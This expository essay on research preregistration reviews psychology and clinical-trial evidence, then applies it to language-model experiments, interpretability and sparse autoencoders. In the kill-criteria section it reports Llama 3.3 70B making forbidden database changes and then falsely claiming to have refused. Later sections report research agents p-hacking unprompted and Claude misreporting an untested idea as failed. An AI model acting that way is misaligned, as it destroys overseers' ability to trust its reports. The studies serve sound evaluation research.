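The rate is lowest in the sample of only registered reports and highest in the one that contains none. But the rates for ordinary papers range from 66 to 96 per cent, so the rate clearly depends heavily on the counting method. Schäfer and Schwarz found an average effect of 0.18 in 16 registered reports and 0.22 in 73 other preregistered studies, a difference that could easily be chance.

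Newer evidence is slightly more favourable to preregistration. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between brain measures and psychological traits. It found at least one significant link in 81 per cent of the preregistered studies and 97 per cent of the rest. However, only 26 of the studies were preregistered, so the difference amounts to about four studies. The preregistered studies were also more likely to be replications.

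Parapsychology is a useful field for testing registration because most scientists believe that its effects don't exist and that nearly all its positive results are therefore false. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, write that parapsychologists had an early form of the registered report long before other psychologists did. Those early reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field.

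### Undisclosed deviations

Plain preregistration may have had weak results partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge for preregistration in the mid-2010s. Authors had to link to their plan and could disclose any deviations on a form, but nobody reviewed the plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected the 38 plans behind the first 23 articles with the badge. They had to set 11 aside, four because they couldn't establish which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked basic details such as the planned analysis.

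In 24 of the remaining 27 studies, the researchers departed from their plan in at least one way without fully disclosing it. In two they followed the plan completely, and in one they disclosed every change. Undisclosed changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding participants (12).

Some of these deviations were trivial. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that removing duplicate IP addresses was too routine to mention, and others had made changes because reviewers asked for them. Claesen and colleagues did not assess whether any deviation affected a result. They also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so researchers who had promised less could pass more easily. Their sample was small, came from one journal, and dated from when preregistration was new to psychology.

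Later, larger studies found a similar pattern. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. In 52 per cent of the studies the researchers left out a registered hypothesis, in 57 per cent they added one, and in 18 per cent they changed the direction of a prediction. They almost never demoted a hypothesis from primary to secondary, a familiar form of switching in clinical trials. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues compared plans and papers for 300 psychology studies and found that researchers followed their planned variable definitions more closely than their planned data collection procedures, exclusion rules or statistical models.

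Peter Clayson, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, led a similar study of research that records electrical activity in the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, his team found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. The researchers had followed the plan in full in only 15 of those. Clayson blames a lack of time rather than dishonesty, and he points out that nobody really knows how much the changes affected the results. Without the registry, nobody would know that the other 293 studies had been planned.

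### The retraction of a paper on replicability

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported that new findings could be replicated reliably if researchers used the best available methods, including preregistration. The replication rate for the 16 new findings studied was 86 per cent. One of the researchers was Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, the organisation behind the preregistration badges. *Registered report*, a survey of psychologists' attitudes to preregistration, cited the 86 per cent figure as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can greatly improve replication.

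Bak-Coleman and Devezer then sent the journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, a critique. The journal investigated for more than seven months before retracting the paper in September 2024, according to *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog. According to the journal's notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the article misstated the hypotheses that the project was designed to test and claimed that the researchers had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the title, when they had not. The notice also raises concerns that the researchers chose some outcome measures and analyses when they already knew the data, and that they left part of their work unreported.

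Metric drift is choosing outcome measures with knowledge of the data while telling readers that the measures were preregistered. The researchers had preregistered the experiments inside the project, but the project's headline claim depended on a separate analysis of those experiments, for which no plan existed. The retraction doesn't show that new findings replicate badly. Even without it, the 86 per cent figure would have been weak evidence about preregistration, because the researchers had adopted several other good practices at the same time.

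### Which conditions made registration effective

In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed evidence from several fields and called it mixed for plain preregistration but much clearer for registered reports. (They mistakenly describe the 69 and 68 per cent in van den Akker's comparison as null results, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.) In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, a summary of their own studies, van den Akker and colleagues write that preregistration spread even though evidence that it prevents bias "has been lacking". The evidence does seem stronger for registered reports, but a registered report combines a plan, a review and a promise to publish, and none of these studies separates their effects.

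Plans also have to be specific. Brodeur and colleagues, cited by Pick and colleagues, analyzed 15,992 test statistics and found that preregistered studies avoided p-hacking only when the researchers had also written a detailed analysis plan.

A public registry is necessary because private plans are hard to obtain. Goldacre and colleagues could find a pre-trial protocol for only 29 of their 67 trials. One paper stated that its protocol was available on request, but when they asked, the drug company told them it was confidential. For many trials, the registry entry was the only dated record anyone outside the team could see.

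**Someone also has to compare the plan with the paper.** Editors at the *New England Journal* left the comparison to readers, and *Psychological Science* relied on authors to report their own deviations. Editors at *JAMA* and *Annals* said they checked for discrepancies themselves, but Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed ones in 16 of the 18 trials from those journals. For registered reports, reviewers make the comparison at stage two, and Claesen and colleagues suspect that this works better than relying on disclosure. Their review can still fail, since Clayson's sample included registered reports and few of the researchers in it had followed their plans completely.

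Comparing reported outcomes with registered ones achieves little unless a mismatch has consequences. Goldacre and colleagues say trialists began using the registries because the journals refused to consider unregistered trials. But the same journals did not penalize trialists for reporting different outcomes from the ones they had registered, and trialists kept doing so. With a registered report, researchers can lose their promised publication if they abandon the plan, but not because their hypothesis fails, so they have much less to gain from switching to a metric that gave a positive result.

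## What a plan for an AI experiment must fix, and how it is locked

A registered plan constrains researchers only in the choices it covers, and an experiment on a language model involves more choices than most psychology studies do. Vaccaro lists 31, in seven groups that run from picking the model to writing the paper. The table covers nine choices that the unlearning team faces, most of them from her list. It shows how each could make a disappointing result look like a success, and what the team would have to write down to prevent that.

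| Choice | How it could rescue the result | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Treat several models and report the one that forgot most | The exact version, and every model the team will treat |
| Prompt | Reword the questions until accuracy drops | The full text, word for word |
| Decoding settings | Raise the temperature, which makes answers more random | Temperature, length limit and random seeds |
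| Retries | Repeat a request only if the first answer was right | Which failures lead to a retry, and how many times |
| Parsing | Mark hedged replies as wrong | The scoring script itself |
| Judge model | Switch to a stricter grader for written answers | The judge's version and prompt, and a rule for disputes |
| Baseline | Compare with a badly tuned rival method | The rival method and its tuning budget |
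| Metric | Report refusals instead of accuracy | One formula, including how to average |
| Threshold | Move the pass mark from 30 to 35 per cent | A number and a sample size |

Vaccaro asks for the model's full identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", since "GPT-4" has referred to several different models. Even the full identifier may not be enough when researchers can reach a model only through a company's servers, because the company can change the model's behaviour without changing its name. She therefore recommends recording the dates of access and keeping every input and output.

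The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) asked three language models to work out the laws of imaginary worlds from descriptions of everyday events. Claude and GPT graded the answers, and a person settled their disagreements. The person sided with GPT in 14 of 17 disputes about a world based on Aristotle's mechanics, but with Claude in 10 of 12 about a world where force produces velocity instead of acceleration, so a researcher who was free to pick one judge afterwards could have defended either choice.

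Zhang's plan required the human check if the judges disagreed on more than 25 per cent of the outputs, and they did in all three worlds. But the person reviewed only the disputed outputs, so any error that both judges made went uncorrected.

### One experiment in 2,430 versions

To show how far such choices can move a result, Vaccaro simulated a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She varied six things:

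- nine models from three families
- three system prompts, one of which told the model to act like a person
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer
- three ways of slipping the anchor into the conversation
- five estimation questions
- two rules for handling outliers

Multiplied together, these give 2,430 versions of the experiment. She scored each on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

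A researcher could choose from these results and truthfully report human-like anchoring in three models from three companies. Readers would mistake the agreement for a robustness check, even though the researcher had picked those models because they agreed.

The spread exaggerates the problem in one respect. Only the outlier rule leaves the models' answers unchanged. The other five choices change the experiment itself, and models may really differ in how susceptible they are to anchoring, so some of the 2,430 results are for different questions. But a researcher who claims that "language models show anchoring" can cite any of them, and Vaccaro offers the simulation only to illustrate that freedom. Her template requires researchers who plan to test several prompts or models to list them all beforehand and report every result. Results from three models are much better evidence if the researcher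 registered those three in advance than if they were picked from six afterwards.

### Pilot runs and staged decisions

Researchers have to test a prompt to know whether it works, so Vaccaro allows pilot runs. They must report how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is acceptable, but the researcher may have registered the one that happened to give the expected answer. Running that prompt on new questions would remove the part of the result that came from a lucky choice of questions, but the effect could still depend on the prompt's exact wording, so readers also need to know how many prompts the researcher tried.

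The template also lets researchers change the experiment partway if they register the rule for doing so. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20 per cent, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90 per cent. Such rules are safe when they depend on something other than the effect under test. The unlearning team could replace its questions if the untreated model gets nearly all of them wrong, since such questions can't reveal forgetting, but not because the treated model still answers too many correctly.

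### Setting a threshold

Vaccaro gives a minimum effect size as one possible decision rule but doesn't explain how to choose that size. The usual approach is to choose the smallest effect that would change a particular decision. Suppose the unlearning team will publish its model's weights only if the model's true accuracy on dangerous chemistry questions is below 30 per cent. True accuracy is the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

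The team's original rule was to accept any score of 30 per cent or less on 500 questions. That is too lenient for this decision, because a model with a true accuracy of exactly 30 per cent would pass about half the time. Lowering the pass mark to 26.4 per cent, or 132 correct answers, reduces that risk to 5 per cent. But then a model that retains none of the tested knowledge and guesses at random, with a true accuracy of 25 per cent, would fail 22 per cent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the pass mark rises to 27.5 per cent and the guessing model fails only 3 per cent of the time. The team therefore has to choose the threshold and the sample size together, before it sees any scores.

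Even a precise threshold can leave room for choice if the plan doesn't specify exactly how to calculate the result. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, on tasks in a simulated company's database. Khurdi compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes that nobody could properly undo, and measured how often a single run would look clean even though the model sometimes causes such damage on that task. The plan required a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5 across these pairs of model and task. The rate is 0.575, which passes, if each pair counts equally, but 0.494, which fails, if pairs are weighted by their number of damaging runs. Khurdi reported both figures and admitted that the plan's frozen wording allowed either, an ambiguity that a line of code in the plan would have removed.

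### Choosing a fair baseline

The unlearning team needs at least two baselines. It needs the untreated model to measure how much accuracy the treatment removed, and a simple alternative, such as an instruction to refuse questions about chemistry, to judge whether the treatment was worth the extra effort.

The plan should give the baseline as many tuning attempts as the team's own method. Suppose the two are equally good and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of about two points. If the team tries 30 settings of its own method and one of the baseline, the best of its 30 scores will on average beat the baseline by about four points. Evaluating the chosen setting again on held-out questions removes most of that false advantage, but if some settings really are better than others, the team's method still benefits from the extra search. The plan should also give both methods the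 same computing budget at test time, since Vaccaro lists extra "thinking room" for one condition among the ways to produce a hoped-for result.

### Kill criteria that can fire

Khurdi set a condition for withdrawing each main claim. While developing the test, Khurdi had found that in 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden change and then claimed it had refused. Anyone grading the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe. Khurdi hoped to make this the main finding, but froze the plan before any contact with three held-out models. Under that plan, the claim would be demoted if the two large held-out models caused damage without pretending to refuse. They caused damage in 16 runs and claimed a refusal in only one. Khurdi kept the finding as a fault of one model family and chose a different main finding.

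A kill criterion is fair only if the experiment could have shown the effect. A model that can't do the task at all will neither make the forbidden change nor lie about it, so Khurdi counted a model only if it completed the task in at least 3 of 16 runs. Khurdi applied a similar rule to the claim that no task caused damage on every run. A model that never does damage would satisfy this claim trivially, so the plan counted the claim as tested only if the held-out models caused damage at least eight times. They did so 42 times.

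Khurdi also set a minimum sample for the miss rate. The figure would count as confirmation only if the held-out models produced at least eight pairs of model and task in which the model caused damage, and they produced only five. Adding a few more weak models would probably have made up the shortfall, since the smallest model in the study had caused damage on 7 of 20 tasks and the most capable on only 1. Khurdi declined to add them because doing so would have met the wording of the rule while undermining its purpose.

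This was the right decision. Models picked because they are likely to cause damage would have changed the population that the average describes, as well as its size. Khurdi instead kept the planned main figure, the development models' rate of 80 per cent over 13 pairs, and described the held-out rate of 57.5 per cent as underpowered. The drawback is that Khurdi also used the development models to design the tasks. Khurdi concedes that a reader who wants the more independent number should prefer the held-out rate.

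### A rule for deviations

A plan should also say what happens when something goes wrong, so that the consequences of a deviation are settled before anyone wants to make one. Khurdi ruled that if anyone repaired the test software after a held-out model had run, that model would no longer count as held out, and the test would restart on a fresh one. Zhang ruled that a plan found to be flawed would stay in place, with a corrected version published alongside it and the change flagged in any results.

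Researchers may still break the rules in their plans. Khurdi's plan called for a rerun whenever more than 20 per cent of the runs for one model and task ended in an error. Two held-out cases exceeded this limit, one with 56 per cent errors, and Khurdi kept them without a rerun. Leaving them out would have raised the miss rate from 57.5 to 62.5 per cent, so keeping them worked against Khurdi's claim. But the plan required a rerun, which could have moved the figure either way. Khurdi gives both figures, so readers can see that keeping the cases rather than leaving them out made little difference.

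### Registering an experiment that costs a dollar

Some researchers doubt that preregistration is worth the time for experiments this cheap. The economist John Horton and his colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argue that it suits traditional studies because high costs already discourage researchers from trying one version after another. They write that when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

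Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion. Costs used to limit how many versions of a study a researcher could try, and without them, registration has to set the limit. At Horton's prices, running all 2,430 versions of a study like her anchoring experiment one after another would cost $2,430 and take about 20 hours. She compares this with meta-analysis, in which researchers combine published studies. Researchers can repeat a meta-analysis endlessly at almost no cost, yet they now widely endorse registering the plan on PROSPERO, a public registry.

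The best argument for Horton's side is probably that experiments are cheap for critics too. If the researchers release their code, a sceptic can try ten other prompts for ten dollars. Vaccaro replies that released code contains only the version that worked, and that reviewers with deadlines seldom test alternatives. Rerunning that code would just reproduce the selected result. Her answer is convincing as long as checking remains voluntary, because the researchers know what else they tried and a critic has to guess.

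Horton's argument also applies to only part of alignment research. Asking a model 500 questions is cheap, but training it to forget something or paying people to oversee it may not be. Yet Vaccaro's reply leaves a loophole for cheap experiments, because a researcher can run a one-dollar experiment before registering it, which a clinical trialist can't do with a five-year trial.

### What a sealed file proves

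Many AI researchers seal their plans with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, the kind Zhang used. Zhang wrote the hash into the plan's header and tagged that version in Git, which programmers use to track changes. An automatic check recomputed the hash on every later edit and rejected any mismatch.

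If a team publishes a hash of its plan in March and the plan itself in June, anyone can confirm that the plan existed in March and hasn't changed since. The team can keep the plan private until then, which may matter if it contains dangerous chemistry questions.

However, a hash doesn't include a date. The date on a Git commit comes from the committer's computer, and the committer can set its clock to any day. The owner of a repository can also rewrite its history. Someone who edits a plan can update the hash in its header so that the automatic check accepts the edit, although the history would normally show the change. The date is good evidence only when an outsider has recorded it, such as a registry that timestamps each submission.

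Even a trustworthy date can't show whether the team had already run the experiment. A team could also seal ten plans, each with a different metric, and reveal only the one that succeeded, which would make the risk of a false success the same as if it had sealed nothing. Public registries make this harder through protections that a hash on a private computer lacks. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after an embargo.

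The physics study shows both the value and the limits of sealing a prediction. In its hardest world, the only law was that every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second. Zhang had registered a prediction that the models' most common mistake would be to assume that some hidden substance, such as energy, was draining away. Only one of the eight failures at the first stage was of this kind, and the sealed prediction provided a record that Zhang had expected otherwise.

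For the two easier worlds, the published success rate of 6 in 15 comes from a later round. Under the original prompt, GPT-5.5 had failed the requirement for a well-organised set of rules in every trial of the force-and-velocity world, so Zhang added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, with cross-references. The success rate rose in both worlds. Zhang discloses this, and each round had its own sealed plan, so the criteria for the later round were fixed before it began. But a reader who checked only the hash of that plan would not learn that an earlier round had a lower success rate.

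### Preregistering for the next model

Using a future model as the held-out test closes the first of these gaps, since nobody can run the experiment on a model before it exists. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Maria Thomas, Kristina Gligorić and Nihar Shah have the researcher use current models to settle the prompts, settings and scoring rules, then register them with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model a company releases.

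The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It might name the model families and set a maximum price, a minimum score on some benchmark, and a limit on unusable answers. If a model exceeds that limit, the researcher moves on to the next release. Without this rule, a researcher could reject one new model after another until a convenient one appeared.

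Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI reviews was presumably zero. In the second, models read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The later day actually had fewer in about half the pairs.

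They then imagined a researcher who wanted to find many AI reviews, or to show that a diet programme had reduced eating on the later day. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some used slanted wording or worked examples, some changed the decoding settings, and some presented ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3 per cent of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day in at least 53 per cent of the diary pairs. They then checked whether each successful hack also worked on the next model with usable answers.

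It failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9 per cent) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7 per cent). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had worked on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single pair of models. Thomas and colleagues disclose that GPT 5.4 came out too late for their registered list of pilot models. Using GPT 5.3 instead would have given five failures out of five.

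Based on their published results, the table below compares the share of all usable combinations of model and configuration that counted as hacks (middle column) with the share of hacks that worked again on the next model (last column).

| Task | All usable combinations that were hacks | Hacks that worked again |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 of 197 (12%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 of 184 (24%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

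In the diary task, success on one model gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next. That fits the claim that hacks don't transfer, but it could also be because many of these "hacks" were luck. A fair coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31 per cent of attempts. Thomas and colleagues say they chose a sensitive threshold on purpose, and that a conventional significance test on 100 pairs would require 59 per cent. Only two of the 184 diary results reach that level. The review task gives better evidence of real hacks, and there they carried over about twice as often as expected from the overall rate.

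On either task, a researcher who registers a successful hack has about a one-in-four chance that it will still work on a model released later. That is far above the usual 5 per cent error rate but far below the rate for a free search, which would nearly always find a hack that works. Four of the six models released after registration had at least one configuration that worked, so waiting for a newer model without committing to an analysis would offer little protection.

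A more cunning researcher might register the configuration with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked most often in the past. Either way, the next model blocked at least 60 per cent of attempts. When Thomas and colleagues compared only one company's models, the figure was still at least 50 per cent, though some of those samples were very small. The procedure also seems to preserve real findings. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the later day really was lower in 55 to 95 per cent of pairs, measurements with the next model detected the effect about as often as second measurements with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

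Besides the narrowness of these two tasks, the procedure is limited because a researcher can't tell whether a result that fails to appear in the next model was a hack or a real property of the first model. The resampled diaries don't settle this, because their effect is in the data, where any competent model should find it. In alignment research, the effect is often in the model itself. If an interpretability team finds that one model stores a fact in a particular place, the finding isn't refuted when the next model stores it elsewhere.

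The unlearning team has to alter the model's weights, so it could use only models whose developers publish them. The next such model might know more chemistry, which would make the same pass mark harder to reach. The team would also have to repeat its treatment on that model, so it would need to register how it sets each training parameter. Otherwise, it could try different settings until one met the pass mark.

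### When the researcher is a machine

Researchers increasingly give the search for results to AI agents, which don't get tired or bored. Thomas and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues (2025) and Asher and colleagues (2026) as evidence that automated research systems often p-hack without being told to. If so, a human supervisor who sees only the agent's final report could publish a selected result without knowing it.

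A recent interpretability project shows how quickly such a search can go. A researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve sparse autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark built around an artificial model with about 16,000 known features, so it's possible to check how many an autoencoder finds. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, trained an autoencoder for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Overnight, the main score (F1, which penalises both missed features and false alarms) rose from 0.88 to 0.95. A day later, with some suggestions from the researcher, it reached 0.97, matching the score of a simpler detector trained with the right answers.

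The danger here was overfitting rather than metric drift. The metric never changed, but Claude saw the score after every attempt and kept whatever raised it. A gain of this size is probably not all luck, and one of the improvements adapted an algorithm published in 2010 that the researcher had never heard of. But the researcher suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one artificial model. In early tests on real language models, some measures improved and others got worse. Testing a single change properly on real models could cost more than $1,000, so the cheaper benchmark received far more attempts.

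Claude also misread its own failures. In one experiment, a bug kept the code from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code had run. Automatically applying a kill criterion to that report would have ended work on an untested idea. This is a practical reason to copy Khurdi's rule that researchers must first show that a test could have detected the effect.

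For this kind of project, the most useful commitment to register would be a single evaluation at the end, on artificial models that the agent never sees, with a threshold for the gain. The researcher plans to build varied models and could keep some of them hidden for this purpose. Software could also record every run automatically, giving readers a complete count of attempts, which human researchers tend to forget.

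Thomas and colleagues suggest building their procedure into automated research systems, so that an agent must commit to an analysis before the model that will test it exists. The commitment would have to be outside the agent's control. An agent that can run a thousand analyses in a night can also write and lock a thousand plans, so the registry would need to show how many plans the agent had submitted.

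## Success criteria in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to describe what happens inside a model, but they have no known correct description to check theirs against. Their results therefore depend heavily on the measure they choose. In activation patching, for example, researchers run a model on a corrupted prompt, copy in one component's activity from a clean prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that measuring this in probabilities rather than logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, can change which components look most important.

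Researchers first judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations, then by how interpretable their features are, and more recently by whether they beat simpler methods at a useful task.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list by representing each concept as a direction in the space of activations, with only a few in use at once.

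A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a much longer list, *z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>), where *f* sets most entries to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>. Each entry of *z* gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> gives that feature's direction. Training minimises

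‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (a penalty on active features),

where λ sets the balance between accurate rebuilding and sparsity. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

The earliest success criteria came from this formula. Researchers reported L0, the average number of active features, and explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always guessing the average. A new design counted as progress if it explained more variance at the same L0.

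An autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the concepts behind them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four standard autoencoder designs the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the true features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent. Real activations are less tidy than these, but explained variance is a poor measure of what an autoencoder has found if it can be the same for designs that find 43 per cent and 7 per cent of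 the features.

Researchers measure a feature's readability by having one language model describe it from the text that activates it most strongly, and a second model predict from that description which other passages will activate it. They usually average the scores over all features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that this average can mislead, because an autoencoder could devote most of its features to particular pairs of words, which are easy to describe, while a few constantly active and unreadable features did nearly all the reconstruction. They therefore weighted each feature's score by how often the feature is active, and published the unweighted scores as well.

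### Tests against simpler methods

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals). They would have been encouraged if autoencoders had beaten good baselines, or come close while working differently.

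Smith and colleagues used a linear probe as their baseline: a weighted sum of the raw activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. The other probes used only a few autoencoder features. They expected these to generalise better, because a probe that uses all the activations can fit accidental patterns in its training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

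They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of the prediction. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the rebuilt activations also scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

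The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for another method to beat it. Khurdi's rule that a test must be able to show the effect would have ruled out using this task to test whether autoencoder probes do better, leaving only the weaker criterion of whether they come close. Smith and colleagues report that five or more features closed most of the gap, but they don't define "close" numerically, so a more generous team could have called the same result encouraging. The comparison also omits one benefit of autoencoders. A feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and the team corrected this before training either kind of probe.

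Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They say this result alone would not have justified the change, and cite other negative results from the same period. They are also now unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Szollosi and colleagues criticized this kind of weak link between theory and test, and preregistering the prediction would not have fixed it.

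Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in the peer-reviewed study *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they chose the best of several ordinary methods on validation data and measured its test score. They then added autoencoder probes to the candidates and repeated the process. The difference between the two scores shows how much autoencoders add for someone who already has the usual tools. They expected autoencoders to help most when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or test examples were unlike the training ones, but found no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

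Two of the authors, writing as Subhash and Josh, describe several early successes that disappeared. On very noisy datasets, autoencoders seemed to win when the pair compared the best test scores, but the pair could not reliably pick the winning method using validation data. In another experiment, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent when the pair combined information from every token in a passage, while the baselines still used only the last token. The win rate fell to 8.7 per cent against a baseline that could also use every token.

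Strengthening a baseline because the method being tested has started to beat it is also a choice made after seeing results. A team that only ever improves the baseline can produce a negative result as reliably as a hopeful team can produce a positive one. In this case the stronger baseline was clearly fairer, since both methods then had the same information, and Subhash and Josh admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

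### What nearly random features can score

If the standard measures distinguish real features from invented ones, an autoencoder with random parts should score badly on them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines. In the first, they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in the second, they did the same to the encoder. In the third, they let the directions change during training but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) The table gives their main comparison.

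| Measure | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches come mainly from the third baseline, which is only partly random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. That is a large turn in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can end up with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it.

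The fully fixed baselines did worse on most measures. With fixed directions, explained variance was 0.58 and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Only about 30 per cent of the fixed encoder's features scored above 0.7 for readability, where guessing would give 0.5. Explained variance and editing can therefore distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, but not from one whose features have moved part of the way. Probing is the weakest measure. At one sparsity level, fixed random directions and fully trained ones both scored 0.70, probably because a few of 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

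Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders. They suggest that a new design should beat these baselines substantially. A team that adopted this rule would need to register which baseline it meant and what margin counts as substantial.

### How the choice of features changed a verdict

Steering means changing a model's activations so that a chosen concept appears in its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of steering two Gemma models towards 500 concepts, and of detecting those concepts in text. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over both models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small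 number of added weights. Difference in means uses the gap between average activations with and without the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

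The last two rows use the same autoencoders. Choosing features by how well they separated labelled examples, instead of by their automatically written labels, moved the autoencoders from far behind the best methods on detection to only slightly behind, but did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the autoencoders' weak performance, and say it would be interesting to repeat the test with better labels.

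In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, such as "baseball", and looked for autoencoder features that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best feature-tag matches and scored the steered text with AxBench's formula. On several forums, autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original AxBench study, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on the larger model. Autoencoders still performed worse than prompting.

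Better features probably account for part of this gain. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested their chosen features under the original labels, where they steered better than randomly chosen ones. They had kept one of the two layers and four of the forums out of their tuning. But the simple new labels also made the test easier, since prompting scored higher with them too. The LoRA figure came from the old labels, so LoRA might also have improved if they had rerun it with the new ones. The two studies also differ because Wu and colleagues measured how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured how well 50 carefully chosen ones do.

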